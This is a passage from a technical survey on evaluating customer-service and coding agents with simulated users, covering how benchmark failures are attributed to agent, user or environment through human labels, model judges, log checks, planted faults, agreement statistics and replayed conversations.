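Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer, with the same agent and tasks. They labelled 45 failures from each condition, matched on task difficulty. With simulated users, they blamed the agent for 48.9% of failures and the user for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the user for 62.2%.

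They attribute the higher figure for people to the ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance that people bring to a conversation. They suggest that simulated users follow instructions more precisely or adapt more readily to the agent, so the agent's own mistakes are the main source of failure. Tests with simulated users may therefore exaggerate the importance of agents' execution errors and hide the trouble agents have with real customers.

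An automatic comparison of the agent's output with the answer key gives this some support. The agent omitted required information or got it wrong in 31.4% of conversations with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% of those with people, depending on the group.

The labels are weaker evidence. The user's share of the blame differs by 22 percentage points between the conditions, with a 95% interval, built from the two Wilson intervals, of about 2 to 40 points. Seshadri and colleagues assigned the labels themselves and don't define them. They tested only GPT-4o, and only on retail tasks. Their version of τ-bench also had the faulty tasks and answer keys described earlier. Like the similar comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, theirs used the same tasks for people and simulated users, which protects the comparison from those faults, but the individual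 percentages could still be wrong.

The label "caused by the user" is also hard to interpret when the user is a person. Only some of these failures are unfair to the agent, so removing them all from its score would go too far. In one unfair case, the customer's card has only $1,131 of credit left for an order costing more than $1,160. The participant must ask about splitting the payment, then about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to the cheapest options, and only then about cancelling the order. A participant who forgets the third request and cancels will fail the task, however good the agent is. A real customer who cancelled would have got what they asked for, whereas this failure occurs only because the participant was acting out somebody else's wishes and forgot one of them.

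Other failures blamed on people are fair tests of the agent. Customers are often vague, so a shop needs an agent that asks for clarification. If a participant describes an item vaguely and the agent exchanges the wrong one without asking, an annotator could reasonably blame the vagueness, but removing this failure would make the agent look better than it is. Annotators should therefore answer the competent-agent question separately, and evaluators should use that answer to decide whether the failure counts against the agent.

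The 62.2% might also rise or fall with a different agent. A stronger agent should make fewer mistakes, which would raise the user's share of the remaining failures, but it should also recover from more of the user's mistakes, which would lower that share. A simulated user's share of the blame should match that of people who talk to the same agent. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, measure the mismatch as the absolute difference between the two shares of labelled failures. The difference is 0.22 for the simulated and human users studied by Seshadri and colleagues.

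## Labelling with model judges and log checks

Estimating the simulated user's share of failures to within a few percentage points takes hundreds of labelled dialogues, and a developer who retests an agent after every change needs hundreds more each time. Many developers therefore use a language model instead of a person to read and label the transcripts. Some also write code that searches the tool-call log for faults that leave a trace there.

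### One verdict for each failure

The code that Yao and colleagues released with τ-bench includes a simple tool that uses a language model to label failed episodes. For each one, the model assigns the fault to the user, the agent or the environment, and picks one of four fault types: a partly completed goal, a wrong tool, a wrong argument to a tool, or an unintended action. Each label comes with a short description. They offer the tool because long transcripts and complex constraints make errors hard to find by hand, but warn that its labels may be inaccurate.

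The four fault types describe agent errors much better than user errors. A customer who withholds an order number hasn't used a wrong tool, and "partly completed goal" describes the result of almost any fault, so a developer who gets the verdict "user" learns little about what to repair.

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench, use a more elaborate judge. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the private instructions, the agent's policy, the evaluation criteria, the transcript and the verifier's scoring details, which the prompt tells it to check independently. It must return:

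- a verdict: a legitimate failure, a failure induced by the user, a failure induced by the harness (the software that runs and scores the test), or "uncertain"
- exactly one primary cause from a list of seven, and any number of secondary causes
- whether the agent attempted the task correctly
- two to four sentences of evidence that quote the transcript or the criteria
- its confidence, from 0 to 1

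Part of the prompt's definition of an agent error is that the same failure would occur with a correctly working harness. The definition does not also require that the failure would occur with a faithful user. The judge could therefore blame the agent for the lamp and the kettle without considering that a better agent would have failed too, although it could still mention the user in the list of secondary causes.

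The judge must also compare any error message from a tool with the arguments the agent supplied. In a shop episode from a machine-translated benchmark that Yano and colleagues built for comparison, a customer wants to cancel an order and gives the reason, in Japanese, as "no longer needed". The agent passes this phrase to the cancellation tool, gets an error, retries, gets the same error and transfers the customer to a human. The tool's code accepted only the English phrase, although its description was in Japanese, but from the dialogue alone the agent seems to have given up on an easy request. For the agent GLM-5.2, the judge attributed 54 of 86 shop failures to the harness on the machine-translated version, and 4 of 63 on *J-tau*.

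Another experiment by Yano and colleagues also tests the judge. They suspected that the simulated user followed its general guidelines less faithfully in Japanese, so they put the guidelines into English and left the task instructions in Japanese. Across five agents in the shop, failures that the judge attributed to the user fell from 125 to 57, while those it attributed to the agent fell only from 241 to 222. If the verdicts were unrelated to the user's behaviour, both counts should have fallen by a similar proportion. The uneven drop supports the judge's totals, though individual verdicts could still be wrong in both directions.

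### Checking the user before or apart from the score

A judge that reads only failed conversations can't show how often the simulated user makes errors overall. Later versions of τ-bench include a conversation review, in which a model looks for the simulated user's errors and marks the critical ones. The review gives the share of conversations with any user error and the share with a critical one. Yano and colleagues used both rates to choose among three candidate simulated users, each paired with the same three agents.

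| Simulated user | Any user error | Critical user error |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54% to 63% | 18% to 24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66% to 78% | 34% to 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% to 84% | 42% to 52% |

They chose GLM-5.2, which had the lowest error rates with every agent. All three candidates made fewer errors with the smallest agent than with the two larger ones, perhaps because a weak agent's conversations break down before the user has many chances to make errors. Error rates for different users are therefore comparable only if the users talked to the same agent.

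The review also seems to mark too many user errors as critical. When GLM-5.2 played both agent and user, 23.9% of conversations contained a critical user error. In the main results, the same pairing failed only about 10% of episodes, and no more than 18% in any domain. Unless the selection runs were much harder, many conversations with a critical error must have succeeded. This hardly affects the choice between candidates, because the gaps between them are wide, but it would matter to anyone who discarded every conversation marked as critical.

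*EVA-Bench* runs its judges before scoring. One judge reads each call for behaviour that would corrupt the test, and a model that takes audio as input checks whether the synthetic voice conveyed the intended words. Voice problems accounted for fewer than 4% of the reruns.

This order has the same advantage as the blinded first pass in hand labelling. In *J-tau*, by contrast, the judge's prompt includes the episode's score of 0. But screening assigns blame by elimination, without establishing what caused the failure, so any user fault the judge misses counts against the agent if the episode fails.

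τ-bench can also check the user earlier still. In one optional mode, Yao and colleagues have a second model call review each of the user's replies and request a new one if the reply is unsatisfactory. This prevents some failures that a later judge would have to explain.

### Criteria tied to the private instructions

When a model judge is asked only whether the user misbehaved, its label depends on how it interprets "misbehaved". Jain and Sandhu leave less room for interpretation by fixing a list of criteria for each task before grading starts.

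1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes four to eight criteria. It works from the private instructions, the general guidelines for simulated users, the tools the user can operate and one sample conversation. The sample shows which situations can arise, but the prompt says not to treat it as a model of correct behaviour.
2. Each criterion has to quote, word for word, the passage it rests on. It must concern only the user, and a transcript must be able to show that the user broke it.
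3. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews each task's criteria. Its nine checks include whether the quoted passage supports the criterion, whether a user could satisfy it, and whether it duplicates another.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 then grades the conversations one criterion at a time, without knowing which model played the user.

For example, the guidelines require every user to wait until the agent asks for specific information. A criterion based on that passage might be that the user must not give its phone number before the agent requests it. The customer who opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and his phone number would fail that criterion, and a second reader could confirm the failure in seconds by comparing the passage with the message.

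The 375 tasks have 2,141 criteria, or 5.7 each on average. An episode passes only if the user satisfies every criterion that applies to it. If episode i has m applicable criteria, its score is

f_i = 1[c_i1 passes] × 1[c_i2 passes] × … × 1[c_im passes]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The User Fidelity Score is the average of f_i over all episodes. It ranged from 0.599 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.864 for Gemini-3.5-Flash.

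Because one failed criterion fails the episode, small error rates compound. A user that satisfied each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 0.95^5.7 ≈ 0.75 over 5.7 criteria. Likewise, if the judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that a user had satisfied, about 11% of faultless episodes would fail. Tasks with more criteria will also tend to have lower scores, even if the user behaves no worse.

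Jain and Sandhu suggest choosing the cheapest simulated user that reaches a required score. If the required score is 0.84, that is Gemma-31B, which scored 0.845 and cost less than two cents per conversation. If it is 0.86, the cheapest is Gemini-3.5-Flash, at about three times the price. But with one run per task, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the 1.9-point gap between these models could easily be due to chance.

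The total score is also a poor guide for anyone worried about blaming the agent unfairly, because the most common fault it counts, premature disclosure, rarely makes an agent fail. A ranking that leaves out the disclosure criteria is better for this purpose. When Jain and Sandhu left them out, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth of the seven simulated users to third, and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last.

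Criteria written in advance can cover only the faults their writer foresaw. Jain and Sandhu list 19 kinds of fault, including self-contradiction, but none of the 2,141 criteria tests for self-contradiction. The same model writes the criteria and grades against them, so it could misread an instruction the same way both times. A violated criterion also doesn't show whether the fault caused the failure.

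### Sixteen causes of failure

Kantharuban and Mueller had a model make that decision, and they drew their categories from the failures instead of the instructions. Their dialogues come from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, with GPT 5.2 as the agent and either people or simulated users as customers.

They took a random sample of 100 failed episodes from both kinds of customer and removed details of the software and the survey that might bias the labels. GPT-5.6 Terra read each conversation with the task instructions and success criteria, and named the main cause of the failure. A researcher reviewed the labels, merged overlapping categories, corrected mistakes and sharpened the definitions. They repeated this with two more batches of 100. The researcher changed only one label in the last batch, so they stopped revising the categories and had the model label the remaining failures,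 using the definitions and reviewed examples. The single correction is encouraging, but the researcher saw the model's label before judging each failure, which makes agreement more likely than between independent labellers.

The result is 16 failure modes. Twelve are agent errors, such as using a wrong parameter, breaking the policy, transferring the customer needlessly, or making a change that blocks a later one. Three are user errors: stopping too early, abandoning the assigned identity or task, and a catch-all for other errors, such as inventing a constraint or refusing a required confirmation. The last covers the environment, including conversations that reach the length limit without a clearer fault by the agent or user.

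A judge that must name one primary cause has to choose even when both parties went wrong. In one printed example, a simulated customer changes identity several times. It gives Amelia Gonzalez's name and email address, the agent describes her orders, and the customer then claims to be Chen Silva. The label is disclosure of another customer's data, an agent failure. The agent's error is serious, but no agent could complete a task for a customer who won't consistently give the right identity, so the competent-agent question points to the user as the primary cause.

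Another customer gives a first name, a ZIP code and the user ID noah_ito_3850. The agent asks for a surname. The customer asks it to use the first name and ZIP code, and the agent refuses. Kantharuban and Mueller blame the agent, because the ID contained enough to attempt a lookup. But the customer withheld the surname when asked, and guessing it to get past an identity check wouldn't obviously make the agent more competent.

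### The user's share of the blame

Kantharuban and Mueller compute the user's share as the number of failures blamed on the user divided by all labelled failures, including those blamed on the environment. The share was 0.21 for people and 0.29 for the benchmark's standard simulated user running on GPT 5.4 Mini. The other simulated users in the table are the standard one running on two other models, and RealUserSim, which adds a persona extracted from a real conversation. The last column is the user's share multiplied by the failure rate, on the assumption that every failure received a label.

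| Customer | Agent's success rate | User's share of failures | User-caused failures as a share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.21 | 8% |
| Standard, GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.70 | 0.29 | 9% |
| Standard, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 21% |
| Standard, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.40 | 0.09 | 5% |
| RealUserSim, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.29 | 0.83 | 59% |

According to the last column, people and the GPT 5.4 Mini user spoiled about the same number of episodes. The simulated user gets a larger share of the blame mainly because the agent failed less often with it.

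The low user share for Gemini is misleading. The agent failed 60% of its episodes with this user, but Kantharuban and Mueller's adjusted success rate, which removes failures caused by the user or environment, is 0.84. This implies that the agent caused failures in only about 8% of episodes, so most of the failures must have been attributed to the environment or received no usable label. If a simulated user prolongs a conversation until it reaches the length limit, the failure could be attributed to the environment, so a low user share doesn't prove that the user behaved well.

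Even when the shares are similar, individual tasks can fail for different reasons. Kantharuban and Mueller took tasks that the agent failed both with a person and with the GPT 5.4 Mini user, and compared the labels for who caused each failure. Agreement was 0.36 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.43) by macro-F1, which averages over the three parties a score that is 1 when the labels match perfectly. Unrelated labels would be expected to score up to about 0.33, so who caused the failure with the simulated user barely predicts who caused it with the person.

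### Why 21% here and 62% elsewhere

Seshadri and colleagues blamed people for 62.2% of failures, about three times the 21% that Kantharuban and Mueller report. Chance can't explain the difference. Kantharuban and Mueller's success rate implies roughly 180 failed episodes with human users, so the interval for their 21% is about 16% to 28%, far below the 48% to 75% for the 62.2%.

The studies differ in almost everything else. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on retail tasks, while Kantharuban and Mueller tested GPT 5.2, a much newer model, on both retail and airline tasks. A stronger agent could raise or lower the simulated user's share of failures. The tasks also came from different versions of the benchmark, with different defects.

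The label sets explain only part of the difference in how much blame the two studies assign to people. Seshadri and colleagues allowed the answer "both", which accounted for 11.1% of the human failures. Without that option, the share blamed on people would have stayed the same or risen. Kantharuban and Mueller's environment category does draw some blame away from people. But even if we count only failures blamed on the agent or the user, people get at most about 29% of the blame in their study, compared with 72% in the study by Seshadri and colleagues.

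The labeller's standard probably matters more. Seshadri and colleagues attribute their high figure partly to ambiguity and partial compliance. Kantharuban and Mueller's three user categories describe simulator errors, and a person who is merely vague doesn't fit any of them well. In one of their examples, the customer was supposed to exchange some earbuds for the cheapest of the other earbuds in the same order. The agent offered earbuds from the whole catalogue, and the customer picked the cheapest. This was labelled as an agent error, a wrong parameter. A labeller who counted partial compliance as a user fault could have blamed the customer instead.

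There are too many differences to tell from the published figures how much each one contributed. Labelling one set of dialogues under both schemes would at least isolate the effect of the standard. Until then, neither 21% nor 62% is a general estimate of how often people cause an agent to fail.

### What the logs show

Code can answer some questions that a judge gets wrong. In the telecom domain, the answer key lists the changes the user must make to its simulated phone. Jain and Sandhu compared these lists with the user's logged tool calls in 658 episodes and found 54 in which the log lacked a required change. In 23 of the 54, the judge had passed the user on every criterion. In 20, it had passed a criterion directly relevant to the missing change.

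The judge's apparent miss rate for these faults was 43% (95% interval 30% to 56%), which is an upper limit for this group because the log shows only that an action is missing. If the agent never told the user to change the setting, the user had no reason to do it, and the agent caused the omission. A sensible next step would be to read the 54 conversations to check whether the agent asked for the action, which is far less work than reading all 658.

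The check also can't detect a simulated user that discloses information too early or invents a fact about itself. It needs an answer key that lists the user's actions, which the other three domains don't have, so Jain and Sandhu left the check out of the fidelity score. Including it would have changed the telecom scores by 0.009 to 0.070 but not the ranking.

Broken messages are easier to attribute, because the log shows which model produced them. τ-bench treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors, retried up to three times and dropped the episode if the errors persisted. Yano and colleagues found that a small agent, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this rule, although half of its episodes ended in empty replies. When they counted these errors as failures, it scored 28.7%. They now count an episode as a failure if the agent produced the broken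 message and discard the episode if the simulated user did.

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which a log check can cover the whole conversation. The simulated user must make a series of bookings and has instructions for what to try, in what order, and what to do if an attempt fails. The environment's responses are scripted, so the correct sequence of tool calls is known in advance. In one case, the user is instructed to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. Monday fails and the user asks for Friday, so the log shows a call for Friday where the call for Tuesday should be.

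The assistant makes the calls in this log, so it could have changed the day. Teja and colleagues can attribute the error to the user because the assistant only has to pass requests on, and a model judge found errors in fewer than 0.4% of its arguments. An ordinary benchmark tests the agent for mistakes, so the same wrong call wouldn't show whether the agent or the simulated user caused the error.

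Even in this environment, the agent affects how often the user goes wrong. One simulated user completed 62.8% of the 500 workflows correctly with an assistant that reported only which booking had succeeded or failed. It completed 92.8% with an assistant that also repeated the details of each attempt, because it no longer had to remember what it had tried. Of the workflows that failed with the first assistant, 82.8% succeeded with the second. The user departed from its instructions in nearly all the failures, but a more helpful assistant would have prevented most of them. When Teja and colleagues made the user keep a written record of its attempts and reason about the next step, it completed between 90.6% and 96.0% of workflows across five styles of assistant. Its error rate then depended much less on the assistant.

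## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

Few benchmarks have a log that shows for certain whether the agent or the simulated user went wrong, so evaluators who rely on a model judge have to measure its error rate another way. They can compare its labels with human labels, or plant faults in the simulated user and count how many the judge finds. They can then use the measured error rates to correct the judge's totals.

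### Agreement with people

Suppose 97 of 100 conversations are free of a certain fault. A judge that passes every conversation will agree with a careful annotator 97% of the time without finding a single fault. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two labellers, allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that passes everything scores 0.

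Sharma and colleagues used kappa to test StressSim's validity judge. They sampled 100 conversations, about half of which the judge had rejected, and had two annotators independently apply the judge's rubric to them.

| Criterion | Judge and annotator 1 | Judge and annotator 2 | Annotators 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.729 | 0.968 | 0.768 |
| Self-consistent | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Progressive | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.921 |
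| Non-repetitive | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.908 |
| Goal-seeking | 0.787 | 0.928 | 0.812 |
| Coverage of required information | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.525 |
| Final validity | 0.679 | 0.840 | 0.839 |

On the final verdict, the judge agreed with annotator 2 as closely as the two annotators agreed with each other, but it agreed less closely with annotator 1. The perfect score for self-consistency is weak evidence of agreement, because the judge and annotator 2 each found only three conversations in which the user contradicted itself.

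Coverage is the weak point, and the published precision and recall figures are detailed enough to show why. The judge rejected 13 conversations because the user had left out required information. Annotator 2 rejected eight of those 13, and annotator 1 rejected three of those eight. Neither annotator rejected any that the judge had passed. The judge and annotator 1 therefore agreed on 90 conversations out of 100, but they would have agreed on about 85 by chance:

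p_e = 0.13 × 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.97 = 0.848

κ = (0.90 − 0.848) / (1 − 0.848) = 0.34

Because each set of rejections contains the next, the three labellers seem to have applied one criterion with different degrees of strictness. Sharma and colleagues consider a strict judge safer because it keeps invalid conversations out of the results. A strict judge is less helpful for measuring how often the simulated user withholds information, since the rate in this sample is 3%, 8% or 13%, depending on the labeller. The judge also wasn't strict on every criterion. Annotator 1 found 32 conversations in which the user wasn't genuinely pursuing its goal, and the judge passed six of them on that criterion.

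High agreement also can't show that the rubric is right. If the judge and both annotators find no fault with the polite simulated customer who returns the pet bed it was meant to keep, their agreement raises kappa even though the label is wrong.

Labellers must also work independently. Kantharuban and Mueller report that their researcher changed only one of the last 100 labels, but the researcher was reviewing labels that a model had already chosen. The rate of corrections in such a review is

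correction rate = error rate × share of errors the reviewer notices

The single correction in their last batch of 100 could mean that 1% of the labels were wrong and the reviewer noticed every error, or that 10% were wrong and the reviewer noticed one in ten. A plausible label is easy to accept, especially when two or three of the 16 categories would fit.

An evaluator who has the resources only for a review can first replace some of the labels with wrong ones and count how many the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer corrects half of these planted errors, the real error rate is probably about twice the correction rate among the other labels, provided that the planted errors are no easier to notice than the real ones.

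### Planting faults in the simulated user

Evaluators can also test the judge by planting errors, which gives them a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered a simulated user in ten ways and tested whether existing metrics gave the altered versions lower scores.

Zhou and colleagues drew their conversations from real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps and games. For each session, one model wrote a profile of the person's goal, requirements, preferences and writing style, and another played that person in a conversation with a new agent. They ran every session with the ordinary simulated user and again with an altered one, keeping the agent, opening message and initial files the same.

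They tested metrics adapted from three earlier projects: SimulatorArena, which covers writing and tutoring; VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users; and SWE-Together, which is based on real coding sessions. A set of metrics counted as detecting an alteration if at least one metric in it gave the altered conversations reliably lower scores, meaning the 95% interval for the average drop lay entirely above zero.

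| Alteration to the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a different goal | missed | noticed | missed |
| Loses its list of firm requirements | missed | missed | noticed |
| Writes in a different style | noticed | missed | noticed |
| Switches language after the first message | noticed | noticed | missed |
| Helps the agent debug its work | noticed | noticed | noticed |
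| States all its requirements at the start | noticed | noticed | noticed |
| Stops early | missed | missed | noticed |
| Approves broken work | noticed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | noticed | noticed | noticed |
| Favours one agent | missed | missed | missed |
| **Total noticed** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

The missed faults include pursuing a different goal and stopping early, which are usually critical. They also include approving broken work, which can produce a false success.

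The combined scores did worse than the separate metrics. When Zhou and colleagues merged each project's metrics into one number, the ordinary user outscored the user altered to approve broken work in only 34% of pairs for SimulatorArena, 37% for VISTA and 29% for SWE-Together, counting ties as half. Someone who used these scores to choose training conversations would therefore tend to keep the faulty ones. One reason for SWE-Together's result is that one of its metrics gives a higher score when the user makes fewer corrections. This is a sensible way to grade an agent, but it means a simulated user scores higher by ignoring the agent's mistakes. The ordinary user lost points because it made about seven more corrections per conversation than the altered one.

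A simulated user that favours one agent excuses that agent's errors, accepts its imperfect work and gives it warmer feedback. A single conversation with such a user may look normal, because the fault is that the user treats other agents differently. A validity judge that reads one transcript at a time would therefore have difficulty detecting it.

Zhou and colleagues' own set of metrics detected all ten alterations. It detects the favouritism by ranking the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seem and comparing the result with a reference ranking. The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Favouritism lowered tau by 0.04 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08). With SimulatorArena's ratings, it lowered tau by 0.03 and the interval just reached zero, so the two results were close even though only the first counted as a detection.

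The score of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhou and colleagues designed both the test and the metrics. They grouped the alterations under the same three headings that their metrics measure, so the metrics fit the test unusually well. The rule for noticing an alteration also favours larger sets of metrics, and their set has eight main metrics while VISTA has three. If each metric had a 2.5% chance of a false hit, and the metrics were independent, a set of eight would produce at least one false hit about 18% of the time and a set of three about 7%.

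A more serious limit for anyone labelling failures is that a metric can detect a fault on average across hundreds of conversations without identifying which ones contain it. Zhou and colleagues also tested this, pooling the five alterations that concern individual fidelity, such as a changed goal or writing style, and measuring how well each score separated altered conversations from ordinary ones. Their best score ranked a random ordinary conversation above a random altered one with probability 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. With a cutoff that let through 5% of the altered conversations, it kept only 10% of the ordinary ones. The metrics that detected all ten alterations would therefore be nearly useless for deciding which episodes to discard.

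People also found the task hard. Raters shown an altered conversation and its ordinary counterpart identified the altered one with an accuracy of 0.56, counting "unsure" as half right, and two raters agreed on only 51% of pairs. Some alterations may have had little effect. An instruction to approve broken work changes nothing if the agent's work is good, and removing a requirement from the profile may not matter if the opening message states it. Evaluators should therefore check that a planted fault occurred before counting a miss against a judge.

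Ordinary conversations need the same care, because they may contain faults of their own or appear to. In one example, a real user asked for YouTube channel ideas and chose alternate history from an agent's suggestions. The unaltered simulated user, talking to another agent, chose internet mysteries. The simulated conversation got full marks on a VISTA metric and a SWE-Together metric, but Zhou and colleagues' judge reported a major change of goal, which they present as a success for their judge. The judge may have been too severe, because the opening message left the topic open and choosing differently from another agent's suggestions isn't obviously a fault.

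The same method would work for a customer-service benchmark. An evaluator could instruct the simulated user to give the wrong order number, taken from another of its own orders, in 100 episodes, confirm from the transcripts that it did so, and count how many the judge marks as critical. Running the judge on episodes with a faithful user would show how often it raises false alarms. The evaluator could also plant mistakes in the agent, such as skipping a required confirmation, to see how often the judge blames the user for them. The results will probably overstate the judge's accuracy, since planted faults tend to be more blatant than natural ones. They will overstate it even more if the real user is an adversary, which may learn to commit the faults the judge misses.

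### How often a flag is right

Tests of this kind measure a judge's sensitivity, which is the share of episodes with a critical fault that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of episodes without one that it leaves unflagged. Even when both are high, most flags can be wrong. The table shows the results when a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 checks 1,000 episodes.

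| | 2% of episodes have a critical fault | 40% of episodes have a critical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a critical fault | 20 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 320 |
| False alarms | 98 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 84% |

These percentages are close to two from the hand-labelling studies. *τ-Knowledge* found a critical user fault in 2% of conversations, and Seshadri and colleagues blamed simulated users for 40% of failures. A judge is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for screening every episode. In the left-hand column, an evaluator who discarded every flagged episode would lose 98 sound ones to remove 16 bad ones. But a judge tested on all episodes may have lower specificity on failures, because failures contain more agent mistakes that it could wrongly blame on the user.

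The same arithmetic run backwards gives the true share of faulty episodes. Let q be the share the judge flags, π the true share, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Flags come either from faulty episodes or from false alarms, so

q = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

or, in words,

corrected share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

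If the judge above flags 20% of episodes, the corrected share of faulty episodes is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or 14.3%. In 1,000 episodes, the 143 faulty ones would produce about 114 flags and the other 857 about 86, which matches the judge's total of 200. The formula corrects only the total, so it can't be used to find which flags are the 86 false alarms.

When faults are uncommon, the corrected share of faulty episodes depends heavily on specificity. If 20% of episodes are flagged and sensitivity is 0.8, the corrected share is 7.7% at a specificity of 0.85 and 20% at 0.95. Sensitivity has less effect. With the same 20% flagged and specificity at 0.9, raising sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the corrected share from 16.7% to 12.5%. Estimating a specificity near 0.9 to within five percentage points takes about 140 episodes known to be free of critical faults.

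Comparisons between simulated users are less fragile. If the judge has the same error rates for both users, subtracting one corrected share from the other gives

π₁ − π₂ = (q₁ − q₂) / (s + c − 1)

The judge's errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it, as long as its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Kantharuban and Mueller's model labeled 21% of failures as user-caused when the users were people, and 29% when the user was GPT 5.4 Mini. If the model had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for user-caused failures, the true gap would be about 11 percentage points instead of 8. But the model may well make different errors on people's messages than on a simulated user's, in which case this calculation no longer applies.

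### Why the test sample matters

Error rates measured on one set of episodes can be badly wrong for another, as StressSim's validity judge shows. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, the judge rejected 49 conversations. Annotator 1 agreed with 38 of those rejections and annotator 2 with 44. Of the 51 conversations the judge passed, annotator 1 considered five invalid and annotator 2 considered three invalid. Measured against annotator 1, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.81 at detecting invalid conversations.

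When StressSim's optimised users talked to the agents, the judge rejected only about 5.3% of first attempts, averaged over the nine combinations of agent and benchmark. Putting these figures into the formula gives

(0.053 + 0.81 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.81 − 1) = −0.20

or minus 20%, which is impossible. The mistake is to apply rates from a sample in which the judge had rejected half the conversations to a setting in which it rejects one in 19. Sampling so many rejections exaggerates the false-alarm rate and hides most of the misses, because missed faults can only be among the conversations the judge passed.

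The reliability of each verdict is a better guide. By annotator 1's standard, 78% of the rejections were right and 10% of the passes were wrong. If the same holds for the first attempts, the share of invalid conversations is

0.053 × 0.78 + 0.947 × 0.10 ≈ 0.13

By annotator 2's standard, about 10% of the conversations are invalid. By either annotator's standard, the true rate would be at least about twice the judge's 5.3%, and the judge would have caught only 31% or 46% of the invalid conversations, compared with 88% and 94% in the balanced sample.

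These estimates are rough because they depend on the five and three conversations that the judge wrongly passed, and the 95% interval for three in 51 runs from 2% to 16%. The sample may also have included conversations with other kinds of simulated user. But even if the true rate were 2%, the judge's sensitivity by annotator 2's standard would be only about 0.7. To measure sensitivity properly, annotators would have to read several hundred conversations that the judge had passed.

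## Repeating the task with a different user or with no user

An evaluator can rerun the task with the same agent and verifier but a different user, instead of judging from a transcript what would have happened with a better one. If the agent succeeds, the original user probably contributed to the failure. If it keeps failing, the agent or the environment was enough to cause the failure on its own.

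Few researchers run such tests. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) used two language models to classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a run to an intermediate state and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

### Restarting the task or branching from one message

The simplest method is to restart the task with a new user. This tests the original user's behavior as a whole and needs only the task files. But the new conversation may take a different route and never reach the point where the old one went wrong, so the result compares the two users overall and is weak evidence about any one message.

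Alternatively, the evaluator can branch the dialogue by restoring the database and the conversation to the moment before the suspect message, replacing that message, and letting the agent continue. In the Cambridge dialogue, where the agent moved a restaurant booking after a vague question about Monday, the evaluator would add the word "train" to the question.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, branch at the agent's own actions, in a simulated back office where requests arrive as tickets and no customer takes part. They replace one action, let the agent continue five times, and compute

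causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after repeating the original action

The second term is a placebo, needed because an agent may succeed on another attempt with nothing changed. Canale and Soulis resumed 78 failed runs five times each with the original action, all from tasks the agent had failed at least twice in three attempts. In 16 of the 78, the agent succeeded in at least two of the five continuations. Without the placebo, a useless correction to any of those 16 would have looked like a partial cure.

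The placebo at a user's turn is to send the original message again. The evaluator must also decide who plays the user after the branch. The original user may repeat its mistake, but replacing it changes more than the one message. Either choice gives a fair comparison if the same user continues in both conditions.

The branch also has to start before the agent does anything that makes the task impossible to complete. If the agent has already exchanged the lamp and the order is closed to further exchanges, no later message from the customer can get the kettle exchanged.

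### Why a recorded user's messages stop fitting

The simplest way to replace the user is to replay their messages from the original conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that changes one of the assistant's replies in a finished conversation and then resends the user's later messages unchanged. Because the user's messages are the same in both versions, they can't explain any difference in the assistant's later replies.

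A recorded user's replies may no longer make sense when the agent acts differently. Suppose a recorded customer said "yes, go ahead" after the agent read back order 14. In the repeat, the agent notices that the customer has two similar orders and asks which one they mean. "Yes, go ahead" doesn't answer that question, and if the agent takes it as consent, replaying the recording has added a critical fault that the original conversation didn't contain.

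Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) faced this problem in *SWE-WhatIf* when they replayed real people's sessions with coding agents. For example, if a person objected because the original agent saved a change too early, the objection no longer makes sense when the new agent waits. Their simulated user therefore works from a model of what the person wanted, what they would accept and what led them to make each request. They compared it with the simulator from SWE-Together, which chooses when to send each recorded message but can't change the messages' content or order.

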